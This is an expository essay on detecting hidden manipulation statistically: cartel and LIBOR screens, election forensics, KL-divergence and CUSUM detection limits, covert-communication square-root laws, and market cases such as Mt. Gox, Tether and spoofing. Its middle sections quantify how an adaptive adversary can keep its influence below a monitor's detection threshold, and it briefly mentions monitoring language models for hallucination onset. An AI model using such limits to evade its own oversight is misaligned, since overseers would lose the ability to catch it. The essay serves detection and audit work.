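Members of a cartel have to agree on each price change, so their prices may stay the same when costs change. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation rose by more than 200 percent. The paper then looks for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002, and finds none. This is only modest evidence that the stations were competing, because the expected pattern came from a single cartel in another industry.

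Long contracts, regulated prices and stable costs can also keep prices steady. But the screen is costly to avoid even for people who know about it, which Abrantes-Metz and colleagues list among the features of a good screen. To avoid it, the cartel would have to vary its prices for no commercial reason and coordinate the changes among all its members.

Economists applied similar reasoning to LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark calculated from banks' sealed estimates of their own borrowing costs. *Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports that from the summer of 2006, the submissions moved simultaneously to the same number from one day to the next. After the financial crisis began, they also seemed too low for the banks' credit risk. *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens* (Abrantes-Metz,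 2013), which advocates such screens, notes that they flagged possible manipulation in 2008, three years before investigations became public.

Identical submissions do not prove collusion, since banks that face the same borrowing costs may honestly report the same number. Collusion also does not always reduce variance. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) argues that periods of unusually high volatility in the benchmark can be a sign of it. The signature depends on the manipulator's goal. A seller who profits from a high price wants it to stay high, but a bank whose trading positions change may want the benchmark up one day and down the next. An analyst who searched for low variance without first stating the suspected goal could mistake the second kind of manipulation for healthy competition.

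### Vote counts and Benford's law

Research on election fraud shows how a poor baseline can make genuine data look suspicious. Benford's law predicts that a number's first digit will be d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1 percent for 1 and 4.6 percent for 9. The law fits many collections of numbers that range over several powers of ten, such as town populations. Invented numbers often have more evenly spread digits, so auditors treat departures from the law as a sign of possible fabrication.

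Vote counts often don't range widely enough for a first-digit test. If most polling stations have about 900 voters, and a candidate gets about half of the votes at high turnout, most of that candidate's counts will begin with 4. Some analysts test the second digit instead, where Benford's law predicts 12.0 percent zeros, declining to 8.5 percent nines. The second-digit test can also fail. Suppose a candidate's count is equally likely to be any number from 400 to 499, so each second digit appears 10 percent of the time. With 5,000 such stations, a standard chi-squared test would almost always reject Benford's law at the one-in-a-thousand level, even though nobody had altered a vote.

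Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, report that Benford analyses of Russian elections drew criticism and that researchers came to regard them as inconclusive. Digit tests may be more informative when the baseline is a similar record. NYU Stern's *Prof. Rosa Abrantes-Metz's research on the LIBOR scandal* (2012) describes a study that found LIBOR far more likely to depart from Benford patterns than another benchmark interest rate. The comparison helps only if the two rates would have similar digits without manipulation.

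### Turnout and round percentages

A better test for elections looks for the effects of ballot stuffing. Suppose 500 of a polling station's 1,000 voters turn out and 250 of them vote for the leading candidate. If an official adds 200 false ballots for that candidate, recorded turnout rises from 50 to 70 percent and the candidate's share from 50 to 64 percent. If this happens at many stations, a plot of turnout against vote share will show a smear toward the corner where both are high.

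*Statistical detection of systematic election irregularities* (Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues, 2012) made this plot for 11 countries. Russia and Uganda looked very different from the other nine. The paper estimated the amount of fraud by simulating elections with different rates of stuffing and choosing the rates that best matched the real results. *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) used the same kind of plot and estimated a stuffing rate of 5.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points. Such estimates assume that fraud caused the smear, but a party that is good at getting its supporters to vote would also raise turnout and its vote share together.

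Kobak and colleagues used a signature harder to explain by honest campaigning. They reasoned that officials who falsify results aim for appealing round percentages, such as a turnout of 85 percent. Russian polling stations report only counts of voters and ballots, so an official who merely rounds the counts will not usually produce a round percentage. The researchers counted the stations where turnout or the leader's share was within 0.05 points of a whole number. If percentages were spread evenly, about 10 percent of stations would qualify on each measure, and 19 percent on at least one.

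That simple baseline is slightly wrong, because small stations can produce only certain percentages. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times, keeping every station's size and letting each person vote independently with probabilities taken from that station's reported result. In 2000 and 2003, the real number of whole percentages fell within the simulations' normal range. In every federal election from 2004 to 2012, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most years and nearly 2,000 in 2008.

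Several checks support their interpretation:

- Elections in Spain, Germany and Poland showed no excess.
- Percentages ending in one half, such as 84.5, were no more common than expected.
- The excess shrank only slightly when they left out stations with round vote counts.
- Results clustered at or just above whole numbers, with a shortage just below, as they would if officials were trying to reach a target.

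Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions. Without those regions, the relationship between turnout and the leader's share also weakened substantially. Getting supporters to the polls could explain that relationship but not the round percentages, so finding both in the same regions makes fraud much more likely. One of the researchers had noticed an excess of multiples of five by 2008, so the earlier elections partly inspired the hypothesis. The elections of 2011 and 2012 are better evidence because they came afterwards. The test can't show how many votes were false, since a station can falsify its results without reporting a round number.

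### Building a test step by step

Abrantes-Metz recommends working out how people in a market might cheat, and how cheating would affect the available data, before choosing any statistics. For example, suppose a city must hold an open competition for any contract worth $50,000 or more, and an auditor suspects that officials are avoiding the rule.

1. **Name the goal.** The suspected goal is to give work to favoured suppliers without a competition. Saving time on paperwork is a different goal, and would not favour any particular supplier.
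2. **Derive the pattern.** Officials could split a large job into contracts just under $50,000. The records should then show too many contracts in that range, often in pairs that went to one supplier within a few days.
3. **List the innocent causes.** Suppliers may like prices such as $49,900, and some jobs really do come in two stages. The auditor needs a feature that these causes would not produce, such as pairs that together match the usual cost of a single job.
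4. **Fix the test before looking.** The auditor writes down the price range, the number of days and the size of excess that would count as suspicious. If no single cut-off is clearly right, it is better to report several, as Jacob and Levitt did with nine combinations that gave estimates from 3.4 to 5.6 percent.
5. **Try it where no steering is suspected.** The same test at $40,000 and $60,000, where no rule changes, should find nothing, and neither should a test on years before the rule existed. If contracts also cluster just below $40,000, suppliers' taste for certain prices is the likelier explanation.

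The comparison cases must be free of the suspected steering. If the auditor took the baseline from other departments that also split contracts, the suspected department would look normal.

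## How much steering can go undetected

A well-designed test like the contract auditor's can still have no chance of detecting steering that is too weak to stand out from ordinary variation. Before opening the records, an analyst can estimate whether the steering would be detectable. That depends mainly on how strongly the suspected optimizer would steer, how much the data would vary without it, and how long a period the records cover.

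### Evidence per observation

Each new observation multiplies the likelihood ratio by some factor. If we take natural logarithms, the factors become amounts that add up, measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7. The average number of nats per observation when an optimizer is at work is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P₁ ‖ P₀) = Σ P₁(x) · ln( P₁(x) / P₀(x) ), summed over the possible observations x

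P₁ gives the probabilities with the optimizer and P₀ the probabilities under the baseline. For the Mt. Gox figures for rising days, 80 percent under P₁ and 55 percent under P₀, D is about 0.138 nats a day. Fifty days give about 6.9 nats, which corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 970 calculated earlier.

If both hypotheses predict the same records, D is zero and a longer record doesn't help distinguish them. The clockwork mouse had this problem, and it also arises when interference with a control system leaves every sensor reading as it would have been otherwise.

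For a steady push on a quantity that varies along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the formula becomes simple:

D = ½ × (push / standard deviation)²

Suppose a share price has no trend and a daily standard deviation of 2 percent, and a hidden buyer adds 0.1 percent a day. D is then ½ × (0.1/2)², or 0.00125 nats a day. A year of 250 trading days gives 0.31 nats on average, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. In roughly one such year in three, the observed prices would be more probable without a buyer than with one. Because the formula squares the buyer's daily effect, halving that effect cuts the average evidence to a quarter.

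Stein's lemma connects the divergence to error rates. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses it to describe what an observer can achieve. If the analyst fixes a false-alarm rate and uses the best possible test, the chance of missing a real optimizer shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of observations and D is the divergence. Strictly, the lemma uses the divergence with P₀ and P₁ swapped, but the two are equal when the optimizer shifts normally distributed data by a constant amount.

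The lemma describes very long records, but for normal data we can also calculate the exact length needed for given error rates. To match the earlier stock-screening detector's 90 percent recall and 5 percent false-alarm rate, the analyst would need about 3,400 days of this share's prices, or nearly 14 years. No test on a price record of fixed length could match those rates with fewer days.

### How long an alarm takes

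Market surveillance teams usually watch prices as they come in, without knowing when steering might start. A standard tool for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each observation x, add ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) to the score.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold h.

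In the example, a 2 percent daily rise in the share price adds 0.049 to the score, and a 2 percent fall subtracts 0.051. With no buyer, the score drifts down, and the reset keeps it near zero. Without the reset, years of trading without the buyer would build up a large negative score that later steering would first have to offset.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts this with older control charts, which judge each measurement separately and so react slowly to small changes. It also plots a series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading. The shift is invisible in the plot, and a detector related to CUSUM takes about 500 more readings to find it.

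A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. Let γ be the average time between false alarms. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms are very rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay shorter than about

ln γ / D

and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: the detector has to collect ln γ nats before it stops, and each observation supplies D of them on average. That paper looks for the point at which a language model starts making things up, where the authors estimate that each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 nats. With γ = 1,000, the detector needs 6.9 nats, which would take two tokens.

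The hidden buyer supplies 0.00125 nats a day, so the same formula gives about 5,500 trading days, or 22 years. But this can't be the real delay, because the detector raises a false alarm every 1,000 days on average even with nobody pushing the price up. The formula works only when γ × D is much larger than 1, and here it is 1.25. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for a series under continuous observation:

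γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D

average delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D

These give a delay of about 430 trading days. An alarm would be weak evidence of the buyer, however, because alarms are only about 2.3 times as frequent with the buyer as without. The analyst can make alarms more credible by raising the threshold, but then has to wait longer. The table compares this buyer with a much more forceful one, who adds 4 percent a day to a price with an assumed standard deviation of 6 percent.

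| Average time between false alarms | Delay, 0.1% a day against 2% | Delay, 4% a day against 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 430 days | 20 days |
| 10,000 days | 1,480 days | 30 days |
| 100,000 days | 3,100 days | 41 days |

The forceful buyer supplies 0.22 nats of evidence a day, so CUSUM reacts after about a month of trading. For comparison, bitcoin's rise in late 2013 averaged about 3 percent a day. But CUSUM would react the same way to a boom caused by ordinary enthusiasm.

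The delays are also calculated on the assumption that the analyst knows the size of the push and exactly how the price would behave without it. An analyst who knows only a range of possibilities needs a detector that allows for all of them. According to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), that detector can be expected to perform worse than one designed for the true distributions.

### The square-root relation

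How much an optimizer could add to a record without much risk of detection depends on the record's length. Random daily movements partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total over n days is only √n times the daily figure. For the share in the example, this is 2 percent × √250, or about 32 percent a year. The total from a steady push grows faster, in proportion to n.

Suppose the optimizer adds a total of exactly one standard deviation of the natural movement over the whole period. Its daily push is then the daily standard deviation σ divided by √n, and the evidence in the whole record is

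n × D = n × ½ × (1/√n)² = ½ nat

The evidence totals half a nat, however long the record is. With so little evidence, the best possible test has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at least 0.62, where guessing gives 1 and a perfect test gives 0. If the analyst accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate, recall is only 26 percent. With a base rate of 1 percent, as in the stock-screening example, only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

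An optimizer could therefore add about 32 percent to this price over a year and escape detection about three times in four. It would be caught 90 percent of the time only if it added about 93 percent. These totals are sums of daily changes and ignore compounding. The next table shows how the one-standard-deviation total depends on the length of the record.

| Trading days | Total push | Push per day |
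|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 0.40% |
| 250 | 32% | 0.13% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 0.04% |

An optimizer with ten years can hide a larger total push than one with a year, but it has to push less each day. CUSUM imposes a similar limit. In the model that Ramtin and colleagues study, the largest total push before the alarm grows with the square root of γ.

Bash and colleagues found a square-root law for secret radio transmissions, in which a sender tries to reach a receiver over a noisy channel while a warden listens for a transmission. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the warden's test close to guesswork. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. For a weak signal, the divergence grows with the square of the signal's power, so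 the sender must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n as n grows.

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary files such as images, has a similar law. An image with four times as many pixels can safely hold a message only about twice as long. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves this for one class of files, assuming the hiding method is imperfect. A sender who could exactly reproduce the statistics of ordinary images could hide a fixed fraction of a message in every image. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that the law depends on such assumptions and cites models in which the hidden message grows in proportion to the file.

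An optimizer can also exceed the square-root limit if the analyst's baseline is uncertain. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that a radio operator who doesn't know the background noise precisely cannot reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long the operator listens. Similarly, suppose an analyst cannot tell whether a share's natural growth is zero or 0.1 percent a day. A buyer who adds 0.1 percent a day to a share with no natural growth could continue indefinitely without being detected. Over 2,500 days this would add 250 percent, compared with the 100 percent in the table. A better baseline, such as the prices of similar shares that the buyer has no reason to trade, would help the analyst, but more years of the same prices would not.

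### Data that help the analyst

An analyst can reduce the ordinary variation by subtracting whatever has a known cause. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) gives the warden all the physically available information about the public traffic on a channel, including its timing and calibration. The warden subtracts the best estimate of that traffic and tests what remains for a hidden message. The number of bits a sender can hide still grows with √n, but it is proportional to the variance of the remainder, so better subtraction reduces the number of bits the sender can hide.

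For a steady push on a price, the total push that can stay hidden is proportional to the standard deviation of the remainder. If market-wide news explains three quarters of the share's variance, subtracting it cuts the daily standard deviation from 2 percent to 1 percent. The total push that is hard to see over a year then falls from 32 percent to 16 percent, and the time needed to detect the 0.1 percent buyer, at the same error rates as before, falls from nearly 14 years to about three and a half.

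Records that link actions to accounts can make steering much easier to detect than prices do. A price combines the actions of everyone in the market, so one trader's effect on it may be tiny even when that trader's own behaviour is very unusual. Suppose an ordinary account buys on half of the days and sells on the other half, while the hidden buyer's account buys on 95 percent of them (invented figures). The account's record supplies 0.49 nats a day, nearly 400 times as much as the price, so collecting the 6.9 nats would take 14 days instead of 5,500.

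The analyst doesn't know which account to watch, so they have to test all of them. To keep the total number of false alarms across 100,000 innocent accounts the same as for one, they need another ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, of evidence from each account. Collecting it takes only about 23 more days. The leaked Mt. Gox logs were account-level records of this kind. A one-sided account doesn't necessarily belong to a manipulator, because a pension fund that invests its members' contributions also buys nearly every day.

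Evidence also adds up across series. If the same buyer adds 0.1 percent a day to each of 100 shares that otherwise move independently, the analyst needs about 34 days instead of 3,400. But real shares tend to move together. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the 100 shares supply only about three times as much evidence as one, and detection takes more than 1,000 days. Subtracting the average movement of the 100 shares would remove the buyer's push as well, so the analyst needs to estimate the common movement from shares outside the group.

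Repeated attempts can expose an optimizer even if each attempt alone would probably go undetected. Suppose a manipulator pushes a price by half a standard deviation each time a contract expires. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a test of a single expiry date detects the push 13 percent of the time. A combined test of 36 expiry dates detects it 91 percent of the time, provided the analyst knows in advance which dates matter and in which direction the manipulator would push.

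### Conditions that help the optimizer

The square-root relation limits the size of a push, but a small push can have large consequences if it comes at the right moment. The borrower in the earlier example must repay a large loan if a share closes below $100. If the lender checks the price on only one day, and the share would otherwise close at $99.60 that day, a push of half a percent spares the borrower from repaying. This push is a quarter of a standard deviation and supplies 0.03 nats of evidence, so even an analyst who knew the date would learn almost nothing from the price.

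Steering is also harder to detect when the analyst does not know its date. A 4 percent push on one day would be fairly strong evidence if the analyst had picked that day beforehand. But a price whose daily changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percent rises by at least 4 percent on about six days a year by chance. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a similar result from the theory of covert communication, in which a sender who secretly chooses one of T time slots can hide up to about √(n log T) bits, compared with √n when the warden knows the slot.

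An optimizer can also adapt to the detector by pushing more weakly when the detector is set to raise fewer false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that if the push weakens enough as the average time to a false alarm, γ, increases, the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ.

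## Finding a manipulator in market records

Mt. Gox is a good case for comparing account records with prices, because both survive. The exchange's leaked log ran from April 2011 to November 2013 and held about 18 million records of matched purchases and sales. Each record included the time, amount, price, currency and an internal user number. Most trades inside an exchange never appear on Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, so outsiders could not group Mt. Gox's trades by account until the leak.

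### Two buyers in the leaked log

Gandal and colleagues had about 14 million trades after removing duplicates. They confirmed much of what traders had written on blogs about two suspicious buyers, nicknamed Markus and Willy.

A single account, Markus, bought 335,898 bitcoins, nominally worth about $76 million, on 33 of the 225 days between February 14 and September 27, 2013. It never paid a transaction fee, and the prices it paid looked random. On March 5, for example, it bought 1.70 bitcoins for $15.13, when one bitcoin cost about $38. The trade just before, between two other users, was for exactly $15.13, so the amount had probably carried over from that record. Some of Markus's purchases appear in the log a second time, with a normal price and a different buyer.

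Willy's first account began buying 7 hours and 25 minutes after Markus stopped for good. By the end of November, Willy's 49 accounts had bought 268,132 bitcoins for a nominal $112 million. Their ID numbers ran from 658,152 to 832,432, although ordinary account numbers at the time only went up to about 650,000.

Willy's accounts had taken turns to spend exactly $2.5 million each, which is harder to attribute to a programming error than one account that paid no fees. Customers also do not choose their own ID numbers. This evidence suggested that the accounts had one controller with access to the exchange's systems. It was not clear from the log whether that was the owner or an intruder, and one early theory was that an outsider had found a way to buy bitcoins without paying.

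### Did the purchases raise the price?

Gandal and colleagues estimated the effect on the price with a regression covering 365 days:

daily price change = β₀ + β₁·Markus + β₂·Willy + β₃·DDoS + β₄·DayAfter + β₅·Other + error

Each variable is 1 on days when it applies and 0 otherwise. The last three stand for attacks that flooded Mt. Gox with traffic, the days after such attacks, and other kinds of attack. The estimate for β₂ was $21.65, so the price rose by that much more on Willy's days than on days with none of these events. The estimate for Markus was $2.79, too small to distinguish from zero. But the two effects were similar in percentage terms, at 4.3 points for Willy and 3.7 for Markus, because bitcoin was much cheaper when Markus was buying. The attacks had no detectable effect.

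The regression compares the days when Willy bought with a whole year, most of it before the boom. A fairer comparison uses only the 65 days from Willy's first purchase to the end of the log. The price rose on 40 of the 50 days when Willy bought and on 6 of the 15 days when Willy did not. If the days were independent and the purchases were unrelated to the price, a gap that large would occur less than one time in 100.

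Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the operator may have bought more on days when demand was already strong. In the last three months of the log, median trading on the four main exchanges was about 83,000 bitcoins on Willy's days and 29,000 on other days. Willy's own purchases, typically about 3,900 bitcoins, account for little of the difference. Gandal and colleagues suggest that these purchases encouraged other people to buy, but a program that ran mainly on busy days would produce the same figures. The regression also has no variable for news, such as the US Senate's hearing on virtual currencies that November. The paper's conclusion that Willy "likely" caused the spike seems reasonable. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers called Willy the primary cause without that qualification, which overstates the evidence.

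### What public prices would have shown

The price was soaring, but ordinary enthusiasm could have caused the same rise. Comparing Mt. Gox with another exchange to subtract the effect of enthusiasm would have removed nearly all of Willy's effect too. On the 50 days when Willy traded, the price rose by an average of $21.85 on Mt. Gox and $20.37 on Bitstamp, a rival where Willy did not trade. Traders who bought on the cheaper exchange and sold on the more expensive one had spread Willy's effect across the whole market.

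Trading volume is not much more informative. Gandal and colleagues screened 308 smaller cryptocurrencies for days when volume was at least 200 percent above the month's average. They found 14,110 such days, spread over 301 of the 308 currencies, so the screen does little to narrow an investigator's search. Prices rose by an average of 30.5 percent on those days and 8.8 percent on others, though the medians were only 2 percent and zero.

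*AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) combined daily prices and volumes with measures of public attention for 24 US-traded stocks. It flagged 233 suspicious periods in 2024, or nearly ten per stock. Neela presents them as leads for human reviewers, and nobody knows how many involved manipulation.

Individual trades reveal more than daily totals, even without names. WizSec (2017), the blog of a group that investigated the exchange's losses, reports that people noticed the automated buyer while it ran in late 2013. So attentive observers could have suspected a program that bought steadily, but they would have needed the log to learn that the purchases came from 49 accounts in turn.

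### What the operator wanted

At the opening of the trial in Tokyo in July 2017, Karpelès did not deny running both Markus and Willy, and called the practice an "obligation exchange". WizSec, who attended, describes the method as prosecutors presented it:

1. The operator added dollars that did not exist to an account.
2. The account used them to buy bitcoins from customers.
3. The operator deleted the bitcoins from the account.

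Mt. Gox then owed its customers fewer bitcoins and more dollars. Karpelès said this was meant to keep the company solvent, not to enrich anyone.

Willy's accounts made no sales during the period covered by the leaked log, but WizSec's longer trade data show that the operation switched from buying to selling in late January 2014 and had also been selling in 2011 and early 2012. Over its whole history, it sold about as many bitcoins as it bought. Heavy selling is hard to reconcile with a simple goal of raising the price, but it fits an operator who was swapping one kind of debt for another.

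Accounts of the motive still conflict. DW's *Former Mt. Gox CEO on trial in Japan* (2017) reports that Karpelès hoped to cover the exchange's debts by raising bitcoin's price, while the statement WizSec translated mentions only balancing debts. *Mt. Gox and the Surprising Redemption of Bitcoin's Biggest Villain* (Wieczner, 2018) reports that Mt. Gox had lost all its bitcoins by mid-2013, around the time the buying accelerated, which suggests the operator was trying to make up the shortfall. But Karpelès has said he did not learn of the main theft until the exchange collapsed, and WizSec asks why anyone who knew only of an earlier loss of 80,000 bitcoins would have bought so many.

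The trial did not resolve whether Willy had moved the market, because the charges covered Markus's manual purchases and left out Willy. In March 2019 the court convicted Karpelès of tampering with data, which confirmed that records had been falsified. It gave him a suspended sentence and acquitted him of embezzlement.

### Bitcoin purchases with Tether

In *Is Bitcoin Really Untethered?*, Griffin and Shams (2020) looked for a manipulator in the much larger boom of 2017, this time without a leak. Tether is a digital token whose issuer promised to back each unit with a dollar. Nearly all new tokens reached the market through Bitfinex, an exchange closely linked to the issuer. Buying bitcoin with these tokens was ordinary demand if investors had paid dollars for them, but if the issuer had created them without receiving dollars, the purchases raised bitcoin's price without investors putting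 in any money.

The blockchain lists every transfer between wallets but does not name their owners. Griffin and Shams grouped the wallets using the fact that a payment drawn from several wallets requires the private key of each one. If wallets A and B fund one payment, and B and C fund another, the same entity probably controls all three. Griffin and Shams then used a few wallets with known owners to assign about 640,000 wallets to Bitfinex, 720,000 to the exchange Poloniex and 1.22 million to a third exchange, Bittrex.

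Exchanges usually give each customer a separate deposit address. Griffin and Shams found that 81 percent of the Tether sent from Bitfinex to Poloniex and Bittrex went to a single address at each exchange. About half of the bitcoins that came back to Bitfinex from exchanges using Tether also went to a single address. The flows in the two directions rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.69, so Griffin and Shams attributed them to one entity. This is fairly strong evidence for a single account but weaker evidence for a single person, since a broker trading for many clients could produce the same pattern.

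Griffin and Shams then looked at the 95 hours, 1 percent of the total, that followed the largest flows. Bitcoin's price had been falling before these flows, and it rose by 1.23 percent in the three hours after them. Over the 13 months to March 2018, the price rose by 482 percent. Without the 95 hours it would have risen by 199 percent, so they associate those hours with 59 percent of the rise. When they repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of hours, the share was nearly always much smaller. They warn that the 59 percent is only a rough guide to Tether's effect, partly because it ignores any fall in the price when the buyer later sold.

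Two more tests looked for signs of a motive. Purchases increased when bitcoin was just below a multiple of $500, where a visible price floor might persuade other traders to buy. This happened only after the issuer had authorized new Tether, and it came mainly from the one large account. Bitcoin also tended to fall at the end of months with heavy Tether issuance, as it might if the issuer was selling bitcoin to raise the dollars it needed to show on its month-end statement. The month-end evidence is weaker because it covers only 25 months and, for bitcoin alone, is not statistically significant without the two months of heaviest issuance.

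In *Was Bitcoin Really Manipulated?*, Kruger criticised an early version of the paper, arguing that buying after prices fall is ordinary, especially in a rising market. Traders might also have been exploiting price gaps between exchanges. Kruger pointed out that past price changes explained at most 1.5 percent of the variation in the Tether flows.

The 2019 version answers the first point. Griffin and Shams looked at other hours that followed equally large falls in bitcoin, whether or not a large flow of Tether had occurred. Over the next three hours the price changed by −0.06 percent on average, compared with +1.23 percent after the large flows. The price therefore did not usually rebound after such falls. They also found that the large account's flows did not respond to price gaps between exchanges that used Tether and those that used dollars, although flows to two other exchanges did.

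The purchases therefore probably moved the price, but any buyer of that size would move it, whatever the motive. Griffin and Shams accept that most of the patterns would also fit one large customer who paid cash for Tether. Tether cited this concession in its response and added that the researchers had no data disputing its reserves. Rajan (2022), in *Discussion of Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj*, notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) later fined Tether $41 million after finding that it had misrepresented its dollar reserves between 2016 and 2019. The finding supports the claim that Tether lacked full backing, but it does not identify the buyer.

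The economists Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj reached a different conclusion in VoxEU's *Stable coins don't inflate crypto markets*, reporting that increases in Tether's supply had no significant effect on bitcoin's price over the following 20 days. New Tether instead entered the market when Tether's price rose above a dollar, as it would if investors wanted more. Their peer-reviewed article, *What keeps stablecoins stable* (2023), focuses on how this kind of trading keeps Tether's price near a dollar.

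Both results can be true. A total combines the suspected buyer with everyone else who used Tether, and a rise over three hours can be hidden by 20 days of price changes. Lyons and Viswanath-Natraj say that they cannot address the findings about one account with totals, and that they do not rule out manipulation. Their result is still evidence against the broader claim that issuing Tether regularly inflated the market.

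### Orders placed to be cancelled

Some manipulation, such as spoofing, hardly appears in records of completed trades. Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. To buy a futures contract cheaply, a spoofer might place a small order to buy just below the current price and several large orders to sell just above it. Other traders see the large orders, expect the price to fall, and fill the small buy order. The spoofer cancels the large orders a fraction of a second later, then reverses the process to sell at a higher price.

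To detect spoofing, an investigator needs the order book, which lists every outstanding offer, and a history of each account's order changes and cancellations. Neela notes that the systems able to detect spoofing rely on such data, which exchanges do not share with outside researchers. These systems look for large orders on one side of the market, followed by a trade on the other, rapid cancellation of the large orders, and then a switch of sides.

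A high cancellation rate is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because honest dealers also cancel most of their orders as prices move. Comparing a trader's large orders with the same trader's small ones is more informative. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person convicted under the 2010 US law against spoofing. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders and 0.08 percent of the large ones. Even if large orders are harder to fill, that hardly explains a more than 400-fold difference. The programmer who wrote the software testified that the large orders were meant as a decoy, which is direct evidence of intent that an order book can't provide.

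Convictions do not show how much spoofing goes undetected by surveillance. JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing that the CFTC said its traders had carried on for at least eight years.

### Manipulation of Indian index options

Regulators' cases can also provide dates for testing a detector. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares. Its interim order lists 18 days in 2023 and 2024. SEBI alleges that on 15 of them the firm pushed the index one way and then let it reverse, while holding large options positions that gained from the movement. On the other three, the firm allegedly sold heavily in the final hour to lower the options' settlement price.

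Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trading as index arbitrage, profiting from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. The firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) still describes the order as interim and contested, so manipulation on the 18 dates remains alleged.

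Chen and Hybinette used minute-by-minute public data and gave their detector three inputs: the price of each option, its implied volatility (how much movement in the index the price assumes), and a measure they call Delta-velocity. An option's Delta is how much its price changes when the index moves by one point, and Delta-velocity is how fast the 15-minute average of Delta is changing. A rapid push followed by a reversal produces two spikes, which hourly data would smooth away.

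They trained an autoencoder on data from 2022, which contained none of SEBI's dates. They then chose alarm thresholds using the eight SEBI dates in 2023 and tested the result on 2024, which had 209 trading days, ten of them on SEBI's list. The table compares four of the seven models they tried.

| Model | Listed days found | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
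| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19.2% |
| Isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 25.8% |
| Separate autoencoders for calm and volatile markets | 7 of 10 | 26 | 26.9% |

The chance that 41 randomly chosen days would include all ten listed days is about 1 in 30 million. But ten days are too few to establish perfect recall, because a detector that caught only three quarters of such days would still find all ten about 6 percent of the time. Chen and Hybinette also disclose an earlier run with the same division of years, so the 2024 data may not have been entirely unseen when they settled the final design.

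If no manipulation occurred on the unlisted days, the false-alarm rate was 31 in 199, or 16 percent, which gives an alert a likelihood ratio of about 6.4. Precision would fall further in a market where manipulation was rarer.

The last row of the table shows the attempt to improve precision. Manipulated days and naturally volatile days both produce rapid movements, so Chen and Hybinette sorted the data into four market conditions, from calm to highly volatile, and trained a separate model for each. Alerts fell from 41 to 26, but precision barely changed, and the detector missed three listed days, including the one with the fastest Delta movement in the two-year record. Another version, which blended the models according to the probability of each condition, flagged the same days as the plain autoencoder.

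Manipulation is even harder to detect when it holds a price steady. The index barely moved in the final hour of July 10, 2024, one of the days on which the firm allegedly sold near the close. SEBI's records, which identify the traders, attribute more than 35 percent of that hour's market-wide trading in futures on the index's shares to the firm. The autoencoder flagged the day, but several other models did not.

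### Testing the idea in another market

Chen and Hybinette then studied *SEC v. Patel*, a US case filed in April 2026. The complaint alleges that, more than a thousand times, a trader drove up the price of thinly traded shares with rapid orders and sold within minutes. Shares have no Delta, so they could not reuse the detector itself. They built a new score that is high when a price rises over ten minutes and loses the gain within five, with more weight on heavy trading.

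The score ranked an alleged manipulation day above another day 91 percent of the time for one company and 81 percent for a second. Speed alone did about as well as chance. The pattern of a push and a reversal therefore seems useful in both markets, although the thresholds and most of the inputs had to change.

A test on more companies gave weaker results. A different autoencoder, with 22 inputs, found 30 of 31 alleged manipulation days but also flagged 28 of 49 comparison days. The likelihood ratio of an alert was about 1.7. Its precision, 52 percent, was higher than in the Indian result only because 39 percent of the test days were alleged manipulation days.

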